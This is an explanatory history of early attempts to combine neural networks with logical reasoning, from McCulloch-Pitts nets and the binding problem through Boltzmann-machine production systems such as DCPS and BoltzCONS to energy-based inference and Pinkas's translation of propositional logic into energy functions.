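# The history of neural-symbolic integration: attempts to combine neural networks with logical reasoning

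## What were people trying to combine, and why is it hard?

Neural-symbolic integration is the attempt to combine neural-network learning with explicit rules, variables and inference. The two approaches come from separate traditions in artificial intelligence. A symbolic system stores expressions built from discrete symbols and changes them using rules that depend only on the form of the expressions. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, researchers wrote symbolic programs that proved theorems, diagnosed illnesses and moved blocks in a simulated world. A neural network starts without rules and learns from examples. Connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple connected units, became prominent in the 1980s.

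Each tradition was good at what the other did badly. Symbolic programs generalise predictably, because a rule applies to any symbol of the right kind, but they break on noisy or inconsistent input and need a lot of hand engineering. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) credited neural networks with solving much of this, but listed cases in grammar, vision and game playing where the networks of the time failed to reuse what they had learned in new combinations. There were also practical motives. In *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a 2005 survey, Bader and Hitzler note that a trained network's knowledge sits in its connections, where nobody can easily inspect or reuse it, and that an expert who already has part of the answer would like to give it to the network before training.

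### Units, weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of units, each with a number called its activity. Every connection between two units has a weight, which can be positive or negative. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias. It then passes this total, x, through a fixed function, commonly y = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

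Backpropagation is the standard way of finding good weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. The paper's networks had an input layer, an output layer and one or more hidden layers in between. The forward pass computes the network's output for an example, layer by layer. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. The backward pass uses the chain rule to calculate how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, working from the output back towards the input. The algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

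Suppose an output unit has no bias and a single input of 1, with a weight of 0. Its total is 0, so its output is 0.5, and the desired output is 1. The error changes at a rate of −0.5 as the output rises, the output at 0.25 as the total rises, and the total at 1 as the weight rises. Multiplying these gives −0.125, the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.0125, and the next output is slightly closer to 1.

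The method was attractive because hidden units could learn useful features that nobody had specified. Rumelhart and his co-authors demonstrated this on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. They wrote the trees as 104 triples such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer), gave the network the first two terms and trained it to produce the third. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the triples, it also got the other four right, though four cases are a small test. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input represented each person only by a separate unit. The network could handle only the 24 people it was built for. Adding another would require a new input unit, and its connections would hold no information about that person until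 further training.

### Rules with variables

A symbolic system does not have this difficulty with new people. In the rule "if x is a parent of y, then y is a child of x", x and y are variables, so the rule covers anyone, including people added to the database later.

Propositional logic cannot express this rule. It deals with whole statements that are true or false, so "Victoria is a parent of Colin" is a single indivisible item, A, and "Colin is a child of Victoria" is another, B. It can express "if A then B", but it needs a separate rule for every ordered pair of people, or 552 rules for 24 people. First-order logic has variables that range over objects, so one rule covers every pair. A rule with more variables replaces more propositional rules. For the same 24 people, "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" replaces 12,144.

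In first-order logic, a single rule can imply infinitely many statements. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that everyone has a mother, who is also a parent. Applied to Anne, it implies that she has a mother, that her mother has a mother, and so on without end. A network with one unit per statement works for propositional logic, but Bader and Hitzler point out that it would have to be infinite for first-order logic.

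The propositional half of the problem was settled on paper before programmable electronic computers existed. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs fire together, and that one active inhibitory input prevents it from firing. They treated the firing of each neuron as a proposition. A neuron that needs only one of two inputs computes "or", one that needs both computes "and", and one with an excitatory input A and an inhibitory input B computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons can compute any propositional formula that is false when all its parts are false. The restriction is needed because no neuron fires without an active input.

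McCulloch and Pitts also designed a net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment. The net's "hot" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed a fixed structure for their nets, which did not learn. They discussed learning as the growth of new connections, and showed that a fixed net containing loops could reproduce the behaviour of a net that changes in this way, but they gave no procedure by which a net could acquire its connections from examples. Besold and colleagues call the McCulloch-Pitts model arguably the first neural-symbolic system for Boolean logic, which is a fair description with the qualification that a human designer supplied all the logic.

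### The binding problem

Combining learning with variables runs into the binding problem, a difficulty unrelated to training. If a network has four units, for red, blue, square and circle, a red square next to a blue circle turns on all four. A blue square next to a red circle turns on the same four, so their activity doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of this problem in neural networks to 1961 and Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network.

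The problem remains even if the network handles one object at a time, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explain with dots on a plane in their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a version of their example with colours and shapes, an output unit should turn on for a red square or a blue circle, but not for a red circle or a blue square. Suppose the four feature units connect directly to this output unit, which turns on when its total input exceeds a threshold. The weights from red and square must add up to more than the threshold, and so must the weights from blue and circle, so all four together must exceed twice the threshold. But the weights from red and circle must add up to at most the threshold, and so must the weights from blue and square, so the same four weights must also add up to at most twice the threshold, which is impossible.

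An ordinary computer avoids this by keeping two records in memory, each pairing a colour with a shape. A network has no such records, and activity in a unit shows only that a feature is present somewhere.

Applying a rule raises a harder form of the same question because it requires variable binding, which means temporarily attaching a value to a variable and keeping that value the same wherever the variable appears. In the grandparent rule, the person assigned to y must be both the child in the first condition and the parent in the second. Besold and colleagues, following the linguist Ray Jackendoff, split the difficulty into four parts. A single thought may need many bindings at once. The same relation may occur twice, as "parent" does in the grandparent rule. Values have to attach to variables. Temporary bindings in working memory also have to connect with permanent ones in long-term memory.

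The obvious way to solve the binding problem is to give each combination its own unit, one for "red square", another for "red circle" and so on, but this takes too many units. In the 1980s, David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton chose to store triples of symbols, such as (Victoria, parent, Colin), in a network, with 25 symbols to choose from in each position. One unit per triple would have required 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 units, so they had to find another way. Nearly all of those units would have been idle. With six triples in memory, each would have conveyed about 0.005 bits of information, compared with one bit for a unit that is on half the time.

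Giving each combination its own unit causes other problems too. The unit for "red square" has nothing in common with the unit for "red circle", so nothing the network learns about one carries over to the other. The unit for a combination also has to exist before the combination appears, yet people understand a blue banana, an example from Besold and colleagues, the first time they see one. Recruiting a spare unit when a new combination appears does not work well either, because a suitably connected unit is unlikely to exist. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

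A localist representation uses one unit per item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Distributed representations most excited connectionists because similar items get similar patterns, so a network generalises automatically. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also affect its response to gorillas, whose pattern overlaps. Performance also declines gradually when units are damaged. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 written words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. When they removed one intermediate unit, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of a different word. They also damaged a trained copy with random noise and retrained it on some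 of the words, and it improved on the words they had left out.

Distributed codes make binding harder, though. Two items that share the same units blur together when both are present, and adding up their patterns loses the structure. Let John be (1, 0, 1), Mary (0, 1, 1) and "loves" (1, 1, 0). "John loves Mary" adds up to (2, 2, 2), and so does "Mary loves John", because addition ignores order. Hinton and colleagues proposed combining each item with its role first, so that "John as the one who loves" has a different pattern from "John as the one who is loved". The sentence is then the sum of these combined patterns. The proposal left open how to build the combined patterns and how to get John back out again, and researchers worked on these problems for years afterwards.

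### Networks that settle

Backpropagation, as first described, suited networks in which activity runs one way, from input to output. Several early attempts to handle rules and variables instead used networks whose units influence each other in both directions until the whole network stops changing. The physicist John Hopfield gave the basic analysis in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). His units are either on (1) or off (0). From time to time, a unit adds up the weights of its connections from other units that are on, then switches on if the total exceeds its threshold and off if the total falls below it. The weights are symmetric, so the connection from i to j has the same strength as the one from j to i.

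Hopfield attached a number to every state of the whole network, its energy. With thresholds written in, the formula is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

where s is the state of a unit, w the weight between two units (each pair counted once) and θ a unit's threshold. When a unit switches on, E changes by its threshold minus its total input. Since the unit only switches on when the input is the larger of the two, E falls. The same argument covers switching off. Energy can therefore never rise, and the network must eventually settle in a state that no single switch can improve, a local minimum.

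Hopfield used these minima as memories. He set the weights so that chosen patterns became resting states, and the network, started from a damaged version of a pattern, usually returned to the original. It could store only around 0.15 patterns per unit. With 15 patterns in 100 units, about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up as something quite different.

A Hopfield network settles in the nearest energy minimum, which is a problem when the task has a best answer, because that minimum may not be the lowest. Suppose two units, A and B, each have a threshold of 1 and are connected by a weight of 3. The energy is 0 with both off, 1 with one on, and −3 + 2 = −1, the lowest possible, with both on. But if both start off, turning on either unit first raises the energy, which Hopfield's rule forbids, so the network never reaches the lowest state.

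The Boltzmann machine gets around this with chance. Its inventors, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, kept the energy and the symmetric weights but let each unit switch on with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

Here ΔE is the unit's total input minus its threshold, and T works like a temperature. When T is high, units switch almost at random. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes Hopfield's. Over a long run at a fixed temperature, the network visits low-energy states more often than high-energy ones, in proportions that depend only on their energies. The numbers for the two-unit example are as follows.

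| Temperature | Chance that A switches on when both are off | Share of time with both on, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

At a low temperature, the network strongly favors the best state but may take a very long time to reach it. Ackley and colleagues therefore started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, but they warned that this method would fail where the best state is deep, narrow and isolated.

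Energy matters to this history because it can count broken rules. Ackley and colleagues showed that symmetric weights can represent "A implies B", even though the rule looks one-sided. The energy function adds 2 if A is on and subtracts 2 if A and B are both on, so the energy is 2 when A is on without B, the only case that violates the rule, and 0 in the other three cases.

The machine can also learn. It measures how often each pair of units is on together while examples are held fixed on some of its units, then measures again while running freely. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference. The rule is simple, but learning is slow. Hinton (2007) explains in *Boltzmann Machines* that large networks can take a long time to reach the steady state needed for valid measurements, and that the difference between two noisy averages is itself very noisy.

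### Four ways of joining the two sides

Researchers went on to try four broad ways of combining networks and rules, which differ mostly in where the binding problem has to be solved.

One approach was to build a rule interpreter out of neural network units. Some groups of units hold facts and others hold rules. The network itself has to use the connections between them to match a rule to the facts, bind its variables and store the conclusion. Critics, above all Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, argued that a network that managed this would only be a symbolic system running on unusual hardware.

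Another approach was to compile rules into a network and then train it. The designer gives each statement a unit and sets the weights so that units compute "and" and "or", much as McCulloch and Pitts did. A smooth function replaces their hard threshold so that backpropagation can correct the rules from data. Bader and Hitzler describe the full cycle as inserting knowledge, training on examples and extracting the improved rules. This approach mostly avoids the binding problem by staying with propositional logic, or by writing out a first-order rule case by case, which makes the network larger.

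A third approach puts the logic into the training objective. The network keeps its ordinary form, but its training error includes a penalty that grows as its outputs depart from a rule. If the rule is not used after training, there is no guarantee that the network will obey it on new input.

The last way is to couple a network to a separate reasoner. The network usually turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and a conventional program applies the rules to them, storing variables in ordinary computer memory. Bader and Hitzler call such systems hybrid, and call a system "integrated" only if the symbolic processing arises from the network itself. Greff and colleagues objected that hybrid systems need more engineering for each task, and that the rigid interface between the two parts prevents them from adapting to each other as they learn. They wanted networks that develop symbol-like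 behaviour themselves, and pointed to the brain as evidence that explicit symbols are not required.

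## How did the first networks store rules and variables?

In the mid-1980s, Touretzky and Hinton at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether networks could follow explicit rules by building a rule interpreter out of units. They chose a production system, a type of program then common in symbolic AI. It has a working memory of facts and a set of rules, each with conditions and actions. The program repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions match facts in memory and carries out its actions, which add or delete facts. *Symbols Among the Neurons* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1985) presented two small interpreters, one without variables and one with a single variable. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) gave the full design of an improved version, DCPS.

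Other networks of the time behaved as if they followed rules, though the regularities existed only in their weights. Touretzky and Hinton thought this was not enough for deliberate reasoning. Someone who learns "i before e except after c" can apply it to a new word, knows which rule they are using, and cannot apply many such rules at once. Touretzky and Hinton also rejected the idea of replacing a rule's variables with a separate rule for every possible value, because such a network cannot generalise correctly from a few examples. Dana Ballard and Patrick Hayes had already designed a network that tests whether two expressions with variables can be made to match, but it used one unit per item, and Touretzky and Hinton wanted distributed representations.

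### A memory with shared units

Facts in DCPS are triples of letters, such as (F A B). Working memory has only 2,000 units for the 15,625 possible triples. Each unit has a table of three columns with six letters in each, and responds to any triple whose first letter is in the first column, second in the second and third in the third. One unit has the columns C F M Q S W, A E H K T Y and B D J M P R, so it responds to 216 triples (6 × 6 × 6), including (F A B) and (C K R). Touretzky and Hinton called this coarse coding.

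Each triple falls within the range of about 28 units (2,000 × 216/15,625). The network stores a triple by switching on all of these units and deletes it by switching them off. A single active unit is consistent with 216 triples, but 28 together identify one, because two unrelated triples share fewer than one unit on average. With (F A B) and (F C D) in memory, 55 units were on. Both triples had all their units active, and no other triple had more than 42% of its units active. An observer could therefore count a triple as present if at least 75% of its units were on.

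Purely random letter tables gave some triples as few as 20 units and others as many as 36, so an absent triple with many units could look stronger than a stored one with few. Touretzky and Hinton swapped letters between tables to even out the counts, which cut the standard deviation from 4.9 units to 1.5.

This memory has no fixed capacity. Each new triple turns on more units, which raises the apparent support for triples that nobody stored, and triples with letters in common interfere most. Touretzky and Hinton measured how strongly the most misleading absent triple showed up as memory filled:

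| Triples stored | Stored triples share two letters | Stored triples are random | Stored triples have no letters in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | not measured | 74% | 66% |

By the 75% standard, the memory could hold about 20 random triples but only four very similar ones. After it stored (F A A), (F A B), (F A C) and (F A D), it became hard to tell whether (F A P) was present, though (G S Q) was still clearly absent. Deleting triples also damaged the ones that remained. Removing 24 random triples left a stored triple with 76% of its units, and removing three of the triples most similar to it left it with 49%. Storing the triple again restored it fully.

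Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, worked out how such memories scale. They called an item that looks present without having been stored a "ghost", and in their analysis an item looks present only if all its units are on. Suppose each of N units belongs to each item's pattern with probability s, and the memory holds k items. A given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. An unstored item is safe as long as at least one of its own units is off. The chance that a given unit belongs to the item and is off is s(1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance that no unit protects the item is [1 − s(1 − s)ᵏ]ᴺ. With α possible items, the chance of at least one ghost is roughly

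P = α[1 − s(1 − s)ᵏ]ᴺ

The best choice of s is 1/(k + 1). For 2,000 units and 15,625 triples, the formula allows 51 stored triples before the risk of a ghost reaches 1%. Rosenfeld and Touretzky measured 48 in DCPS, so the column structure of the tables reduced capacity very little. The capacity is higher than 20 because the test for presence is stricter, but under this test a triple disappears if it loses a single unit.

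For a fixed number of possible items and a fixed risk, capacity grows in proportion to the number of units. The number of possible items can grow exponentially with the number of units. At a capacity of 51, doubling the number of possible triples takes only about 100 extra units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky also noted that Paul Smolensky had shown the DCPS memory to be a special case of his tensor product representation, a vector code for structures.

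### Making both conditions agree

A typical DCPS rule has two conditions, (x A B) and (x C D), and actions such as adding (G x P) and deleting (x R x). It applies to (F A B) with (F C D), or to (G A B) with (G C D), but not to (F A B) with (G C D). To apply a rule, the network must retrieve two triples from memory, find the rule they fit, and check that x has the same value in both. Separate groups of units do these jobs at the same time.

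Two groups of 2,000 units, which Touretzky and Hinton called clause spaces, each pick out the triple for one condition. Every unit in a clause space corresponds to one unit in working memory and can switch on only if that memory unit is on. The units within a clause space also inhibit each other, so only about 28 can stay on, enough for one triple. Before the network settles, the active units might include 15 from one triple and 10 from another.

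The rule units help determine which triple wins. Each rule has 40 units. Roughly 115 units in the first clause space respond to triples with A in second position and B in third, whatever the first letter, and each rule unit connects to 40 of them. It has matching connections to the second clause space for C and D. Units for the same rule excite each other and inhibit units for other rules until one rule is left.

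Without the 333 bind units, the rule units would accept (F A B) with (G C D). Each bind unit stands for three letters, such as F, J and W, and each letter has 40 bind units, except Y, which has 39. The bind units for F have two-way connections to units in both clause spaces that respond to triples beginning with F. If the units for (F A B) become more active in the first clause space, they excite the bind units for F, which then strengthen triples beginning with F in the second. The bind units also inhibit each other until one letter wins, and that letter is the value of x.

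DCPS uses the same bind units for every rule, so it needs 240 rule units and 333 bind units for six rules. A separate group of 40 units for each combination of rule and letter would take 1,000 units per rule, or 6,000 for all six.

Touretzky and Hinton took the idea from vision. In *A Parallel Computation That Assigns Canonical Object-Based Frames of Reference*, Hinton (1981) asked how a network could recognise a familiar shape from an unfamiliar viewpoint. In his design, some units represent features as they fall on the retina and others represent features relative to the object. A third set, the mapping units, has one unit for each possible relationship between the two. Each mapping unit connects every retinal unit to the object unit that corresponds to it under that relationship. The object unit receives the product of the retinal and mapping units' activities, and the mapping unit receives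 the product of the retinal and object units' activities.

Suppose a familiar shape has similar features at positions 1 and 3, and the image has them at positions 4 and 6. Pairing 1 with 4 and 3 with 6 implies a shift of 3 both times, while the wrong pairings imply shifts of 5 and 1. The mapping unit for a shift of 3 receives twice as much input as any other. As it becomes more active, it and the familiar shape strengthen each other, and the network settles on a shape and a viewpoint together. Hinton outlined the design without reporting a simulation. In DCPS, the value of x takes the place of the viewpoint, because every part of a match has to agree on it.

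### One match from start to finish

Touretzky and Hinton set the weights so that a correct match has the lowest energy, and used the random switching of units in a Boltzmann machine to search for that match. Suppose memory contains (F A B) and (F C D), and the rule above is one of six.

All the clause, rule and bind units are off at the start. The network first runs for two cycles at a temperature of 300. In each cycle, a clause unit gets one chance, on average, to change state. So many units turn on that the energy rises to between 12,000 and 17,000, but units that belong to a complete or partial match turn on more often than the rest.

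The temperature then drops to 33 for up to ten cycles, when most of the matching happens. Units for (F A B) in the first clause space excite the rule's units, which excite units for (x C D) in the second, while the bind units for F push both spaces towards triples beginning with F. A rule or letter can come close to winning, fade and then recover. Once the energy drops below 2,500, the network is unlikely to leave its current state, and it runs four cycles at a temperature of 0.1, which is low enough that chance has little effect. About 28 units are now on in each clause space, along with the rule's 40 units and F's 40 bind units.

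The network may settle on a partial match even when no rule fits. To reject such matches, it raises the thresholds of the clause and rule units by 50 and those of the bind units by 30, then runs five more cycles at a temperature near zero. In a correct match, a clause unit receives about 900 from its memory unit, 70 from rule units and 66 from bind units, less 54 from inhibition. The total of about 980 exceeds even the raised threshold of 951. If memory had contained (F A B) and (G C D) instead, those triples would have satisfied the rule units, but the bind units could not have fully supported both. With F as the winning letter, the clause units for (G C D) would get much less than 66 from the bind units, and their total input would fall below 951. They would then switch off, the rule units would lose support, and the rest of the network would switch off too.

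The network cannot use the higher thresholds from the start, because a state with every unit off would then have lower energy than the correct match. In 1985, Touretzky and Hinton had used a cruder test that compared the final energy of the whole network with a fixed limit. That test required information that is not available to any individual unit.

After a successful match, one-way connections from the rule units to the memory units open briefly so that the rule can change memory. A rule that adds (G x P) has connections from its rule units to the memory units for every triple of that form, but each connection works only if enough bind units for its value of x are on. Since x is F, only the connections for (G F P) work, and they switch on its units. Inhibitory connections switch off the units for (F R F) in the same way. A memory unit changes only when several rule units act on it together,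 so a few stray signals have no effect. The connections then close and the next match begins.

Because the bind units select which connections open, a rule can also write a different letter from the one it matched. For example, if the bind units for A open the connections for B, those for B open the connections for C, and so on, the rule advances the letter by one each time it fires, as a counter would.

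### What the system could and could not do

DCPS ran overnight through more than 1,000 firings of a six-rule loop without an error. Memory contained only two triples at a time, and each firing added one and deleted one. The shared memory did not decay under these repeated changes, but the run was not a demanding test of search. In the version that Touretzky and Hinton described in 1985, a run of this length used rules without variables, and a similar test with variables gave "equally encouraging results". The largest rule set had 17 rules and ran on a slightly modified version of DCPS that rearranged the parse trees of sentences. Each match took about 90 seconds, including time spent updating the display, on a Symbolics 3600, a computer built for the Lisp programming language.

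The system struggled when several wrong answers were nearly right. In one case that Touretzky and Hinton constructed, rule 1 needs (x A A) and (x B B), rule 2 needs (x C C) and (x D D), and rule 3 needs (x E E) and (x F F). Memory contains six triples, which can form 36 ordered pairs. Only one pair is a correct match, but four others come close:

| First triple | Second triple | Rule units | Bind units |
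|---|---|---|---|
| (J A A) | (K B B) | rule 1 fully supported | split between J and K |
| (J A A) | (J D D) | split between rules 1 and 2 | J fully supported |
| (K C C) | (J D D) | rule 2 fully supported | split between J and K |
| (K C C) | (K B B) | split between rules 1 and 2 | K fully supported |
| (M E E) | (M F F) | rule 3 fully supported | M fully supported |

Each partial match is a local energy minimum. The correct match has lower energy, so slow enough cooling would find it in theory, but the more partial matches there are, the more likely the network is to stop at one.

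Wrong rules can also reinforce each other. If four rules each need (M J J), which is in memory, and another triple that is not in memory, none of them can fire. But all four still push the first clause space towards (M J J), and the one rule that does fit has to overcome their combined effect.

DCPS handled only rules with two conditions and one variable, which always came first in both conditions. Touretzky and Hinton assumed that only one rule, with one value for its variable, would match at any time. They set the weights by hand, partly by calculation and partly by trial and error, instead of training the network.

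DCPS could also apply only one rule at a time. If two rules and two letters were active together, the network had no way to record which letter belonged to which rule, the same problem as with the red square and the blue circle. Hinton had run into this problem in 1981. If one set of mapping units handles shifts and another handles rotations, activating two shifts and two rotations at once produces all four combinations, including two unintended ones. DCPS could search many rules and values in parallel, but it could represent a pairing only by settling on one rule and one value. Touretzky and Hinton found this limit somewhat plausible psychologically, citing a suggestion by Allen Newell, a pioneer of symbolic AI, that variable binding may be one of the things that force people to think in sequence.

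DCPS disproved any strong claim that networks with distributed representations could not process symbols, but Touretzky and Hinton acknowledged the most serious objection, that it was a simple production system built in a "peculiarly inefficient way". They answered that a network can find the best available match when no rule fits exactly, whereas a standard interpreter of the time looked for exact matches. They had not demonstrated this advantage, however, and the step that raises the thresholds discards partial matches. DCPS also made no use of similarity between triples, since the letters that shared a unit were chosen arbitrarily, so it lost the automatic generalisation that had made distributed representations attractive.

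### Lists and trees

Triples can also represent lists and trees, whose parts can themselves be lists and trees. *BoltzCONS* (Touretzky, 1986) stored them in the same memory. Lisp builds these structures from cells with two halves, called the car and the cdr. In a simple list, the car holds an item and the cdr points to the next cell. BoltzCONS gives each cell a name, or tag, and stores it as a triple of tag, car and cdr. The list (A B C D) becomes (p A q), (q B r), (r C s) and (s D nil).

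BoltzCONS has one group of units that selects a single triple from memory, like a clause space in DCPS, and three groups of bind units, for the tag, the car and the cdr. To remove the first item from the list, it deletes (p A q) from memory and copies q from the cdr units to the tag units. It then holds the tag units fixed while the other groups settle, and the only stored triple that fits is (q B r), the new front of the list. To add E at the front, it copies q to the cdr units, puts E in the car units and puts a new tag, t, in the tag units. It then stores the resulting triple, (t E q), in memory.

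BoltzCONS can search by any of the three positions in a triple, so it can follow pointers backwards. In Lisp a cell has no record of which cell points to it, so a program that visits every part of a tree normally keeps a list of places to return to, which BoltzCONS doesn't need. For example, in a tree stored as (v w y), (w A x), (x B C) and (y D E), the network has to find the cell above x after visiting B and C. It first searches for a triple with x as its car. None exists, so the network settles in a shallow minimum, and raising the thresholds turns every unit off, as in DCPS. It then searches for x as the cdr and finds (w A x). Searching for w as the car gives (v w y), and from there it goes on to y.

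The method works in principle for trees of any depth, provided that only one cell points to each part. In practice, the memory limited BoltzCONS to about a dozen triples and 25 symbols. A Lisp program controlled when the network copied, held or settled, and supplied the new tags. For one task, rearranging parse trees, Touretzky later replaced this program with a modified version of DCPS, whose rules sent commands to BoltzCONS.

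In *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks*, Touretzky and Derthick (1987) compared BoltzCONS with what they wanted from symbols. It could move a symbol from one structure to another, store structures and retrieve them from any part, and change them as it ran. But its patterns did not reflect the symbols' meanings, so those for "cat" and "dog" would be as unrelated as any other two. It also could not find the closest match to a request when there was no exact one.

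## Can a network reason by minimising energy?

DCPS had to settle once for every rule it applied. Other researchers in the 1980s hoped to carry out a whole piece of reasoning in one or two settlings, using an energy function that counts broken rules, as Ackley and colleagues had done for "A implies B". Any state with zero energy then obeys every rule. Finding such a state is the satisfiability problem, which is to make each basic statement true or false so that every clause in a set is true. A clause is a statement of the form "A or B or not C", and each of its parts is a literal.

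### Proofs that switch a network off

Dana Ballard and Patrick Hayes, at the University of Rochester, started from the observation that people make complex decisions within a few hundred milliseconds, drawing on a great many facts. In the worst case, the known algorithms for logical inference did little better than trying every possibility. In *Parallel Logical Inference*, Ballard and Hayes (1984) conjectured that a parallel machine could make these quick inferences in constant time, however many facts it stored. They accepted that such a machine would fail on harder cases, much as a person may fail to identify an object and have to move closer to look again.

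Their network proves a statement by contradiction. It adds the statement's negation to the known clauses and tries to show that the clauses cannot all be true. The basic step, resolution, cancels a literal in one clause against its opposite in another. For example, when x is Anne, "x is not a parent, or x is an adult" and "Anne is a parent" give "Anne is an adult".

In *Parallel Logical Inference and Energy Minimization* (1986), Ballard worked out the weights for this network. It has units for clauses, for the literals in each clause, for every possible cancellation and for every possible assignment of a value to a variable. A state has a very high energy if a literal has no partner to cancel with, or more than one, or if a variable has two values at once. Among the remaining states, the energy falls as more units switch on.

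Suppose the network has to prove that Anne is an adult from the two clauses above. The third clause is then "Anne is not an adult". In the first settling, everything stays on, because each literal has exactly one opposite and both cancellations need x to be Anne. The thresholds then change so switching off a clause with only one literal lowers the energy. "Anne is a parent" switches off, along with the literal it cancels, "x is not a parent". "Anne is not an adult" switches off with "x is an adult". The rule has no literals left, so it switches off too. There is a proof if the whole network switches off; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

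The method can use each clause only once. To prove that Anne and Bob are both adults, it needs the rule with x as Anne and again with x as Bob, but x can't take both values at once. Ballard could avoid this by giving the network a separate copy of the rule for each person, but the number of copies then multiplies with every extra variable, as it does in propositional logic. The known clauses also had to be consistent, and the designer had to wire in the question beforehand. Ballard proved that the lowest-energy states were the right ones, but he ran no simulations, and he admitted that the one available proof of convergence gave a discouraging estimate of the running time.

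### Finding a plausible answer

μKLONE, which Mark Derthick developed at Carnegie Mellon, looked for the most plausible situation instead of a proof. In his main example, the stored beliefs include that Ted is a professional sailor and that one of his interests has to do with television. The user asks what Ted's job and hobby would be if he were a millionaire playboy. According to the stored beliefs, a millionaire playboy has an expensive hobby and at least one job, and all his jobs are armchair activities. Sailing is a vigorous activity, so Ted cannot be both a professional sailor and a millionaire playboy.

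In ordinary logic, a contradiction like this makes a set of beliefs useless for reasoning, because any statement follows from it. μKLONE assigns each belief a penalty for violating it, and the network settles into a state with a low total penalty. In this case, the resulting state represented Ted as a hobby sailor who manages a television network for a living.

The answer depended partly on overlapping patterns, the advantage of distributed representations that DCPS had lost. The patterns for "has job" and "has hobby" both include a feature for "has interest". When the armchair rule switched off the feature that made sailing a job, the "has interest" feature stayed on, and the need for an expensive hobby led the network to treat sailing as Ted's hobby. The answer also depended on weights that Derthick had adjusted by hand so that "sailing is Ted's job" was the easiest of the conflicting beliefs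 to give up.

For beliefs about Ted and six activities, μKLONE needed 2,531 units and 16,959 connections, and took about ten minutes of computing time to produce an answer. The number of units grew with the cube of the number of beliefs and the number of connections with the fourth power, so doubling the number of beliefs would have required eight times as many units and sixteen times as many connections. Each question also had to be about a single individual.

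### Translating logic into energy

Ballard and Derthick each designed a network for a particular kind of reasoning. Gadi Pinkas, at Washington University in St. Louis, found a general translation between propositional logic and energy functions. His paper *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability* (1991) showed that for any satisfiable formula there is an energy function whose lowest states are exactly the truth assignments that satisfy the formula. It also showed that every energy function of the Hopfield kind describes some satisfiable formula.

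The translation treats true as 1 and false as 0. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A and B" becomes the product AB. These two operations can express any formula, and the result is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for breaking a formula is 1 minus this result. "A implies B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so its penalty is A(1 − B).

Take the two statements "A" and "A implies B". Their penalties add up to

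(1 − A) + A(1 − B) = 1 − AB

which is 0 when A and B are both true and 1 in the other three cases. A network that minimises it needs only two units, joined by a weight of 1, with thresholds of 0. Its lowest state contains the conclusion B, although nobody told the network that B was true.

This small network can still fail. If both units are off at the start, each has a total input of 0, which does not exceed its threshold, so both stay off under Hopfield's rule. Doubling the penalty for breaking "A" changes the energy to 2(1 − A) + A(1 − B) = 2 − A − AB, so A now switches on by itself and then switches on B. The lowest-energy state is the same, but the network can now reach it from any starting point. The choice of penalties can therefore affect whether a network finds the answer, even when it doesn't change the answer.

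A clause with three literals causes another difficulty. "If A and B, then C" has the penalty AB(1 − C) = AB − ABC. The term ABC involves three units at once, but an ordinary connection joins only two. Pinkas replaced such terms with a hidden unit, h. In its simplest form, the replacement for −ABC is the lowest value, over h = 0 and h = 1, of

h(2 − A − B − C)

If A, B and C are all on, the bracket is −1, so the lowest value is −1, with h on. If two are on, the bracket is 0, so the value is 0 whether h is on or off. If fewer are on, the bracket is positive, so the lowest value is 0, with h off. The lowest value equals −ABC in every case, and the expression needs only connections between pairs. Blutner's *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory* (2009) uses h(5 − 2A − 2B − 2C) instead. This bracket is −1 when three units are on and +1 when two are, so there is never a tie between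 h on and h off. Pinkas's *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (1993) gave a method that translates any formula in time and space proportional to its length.

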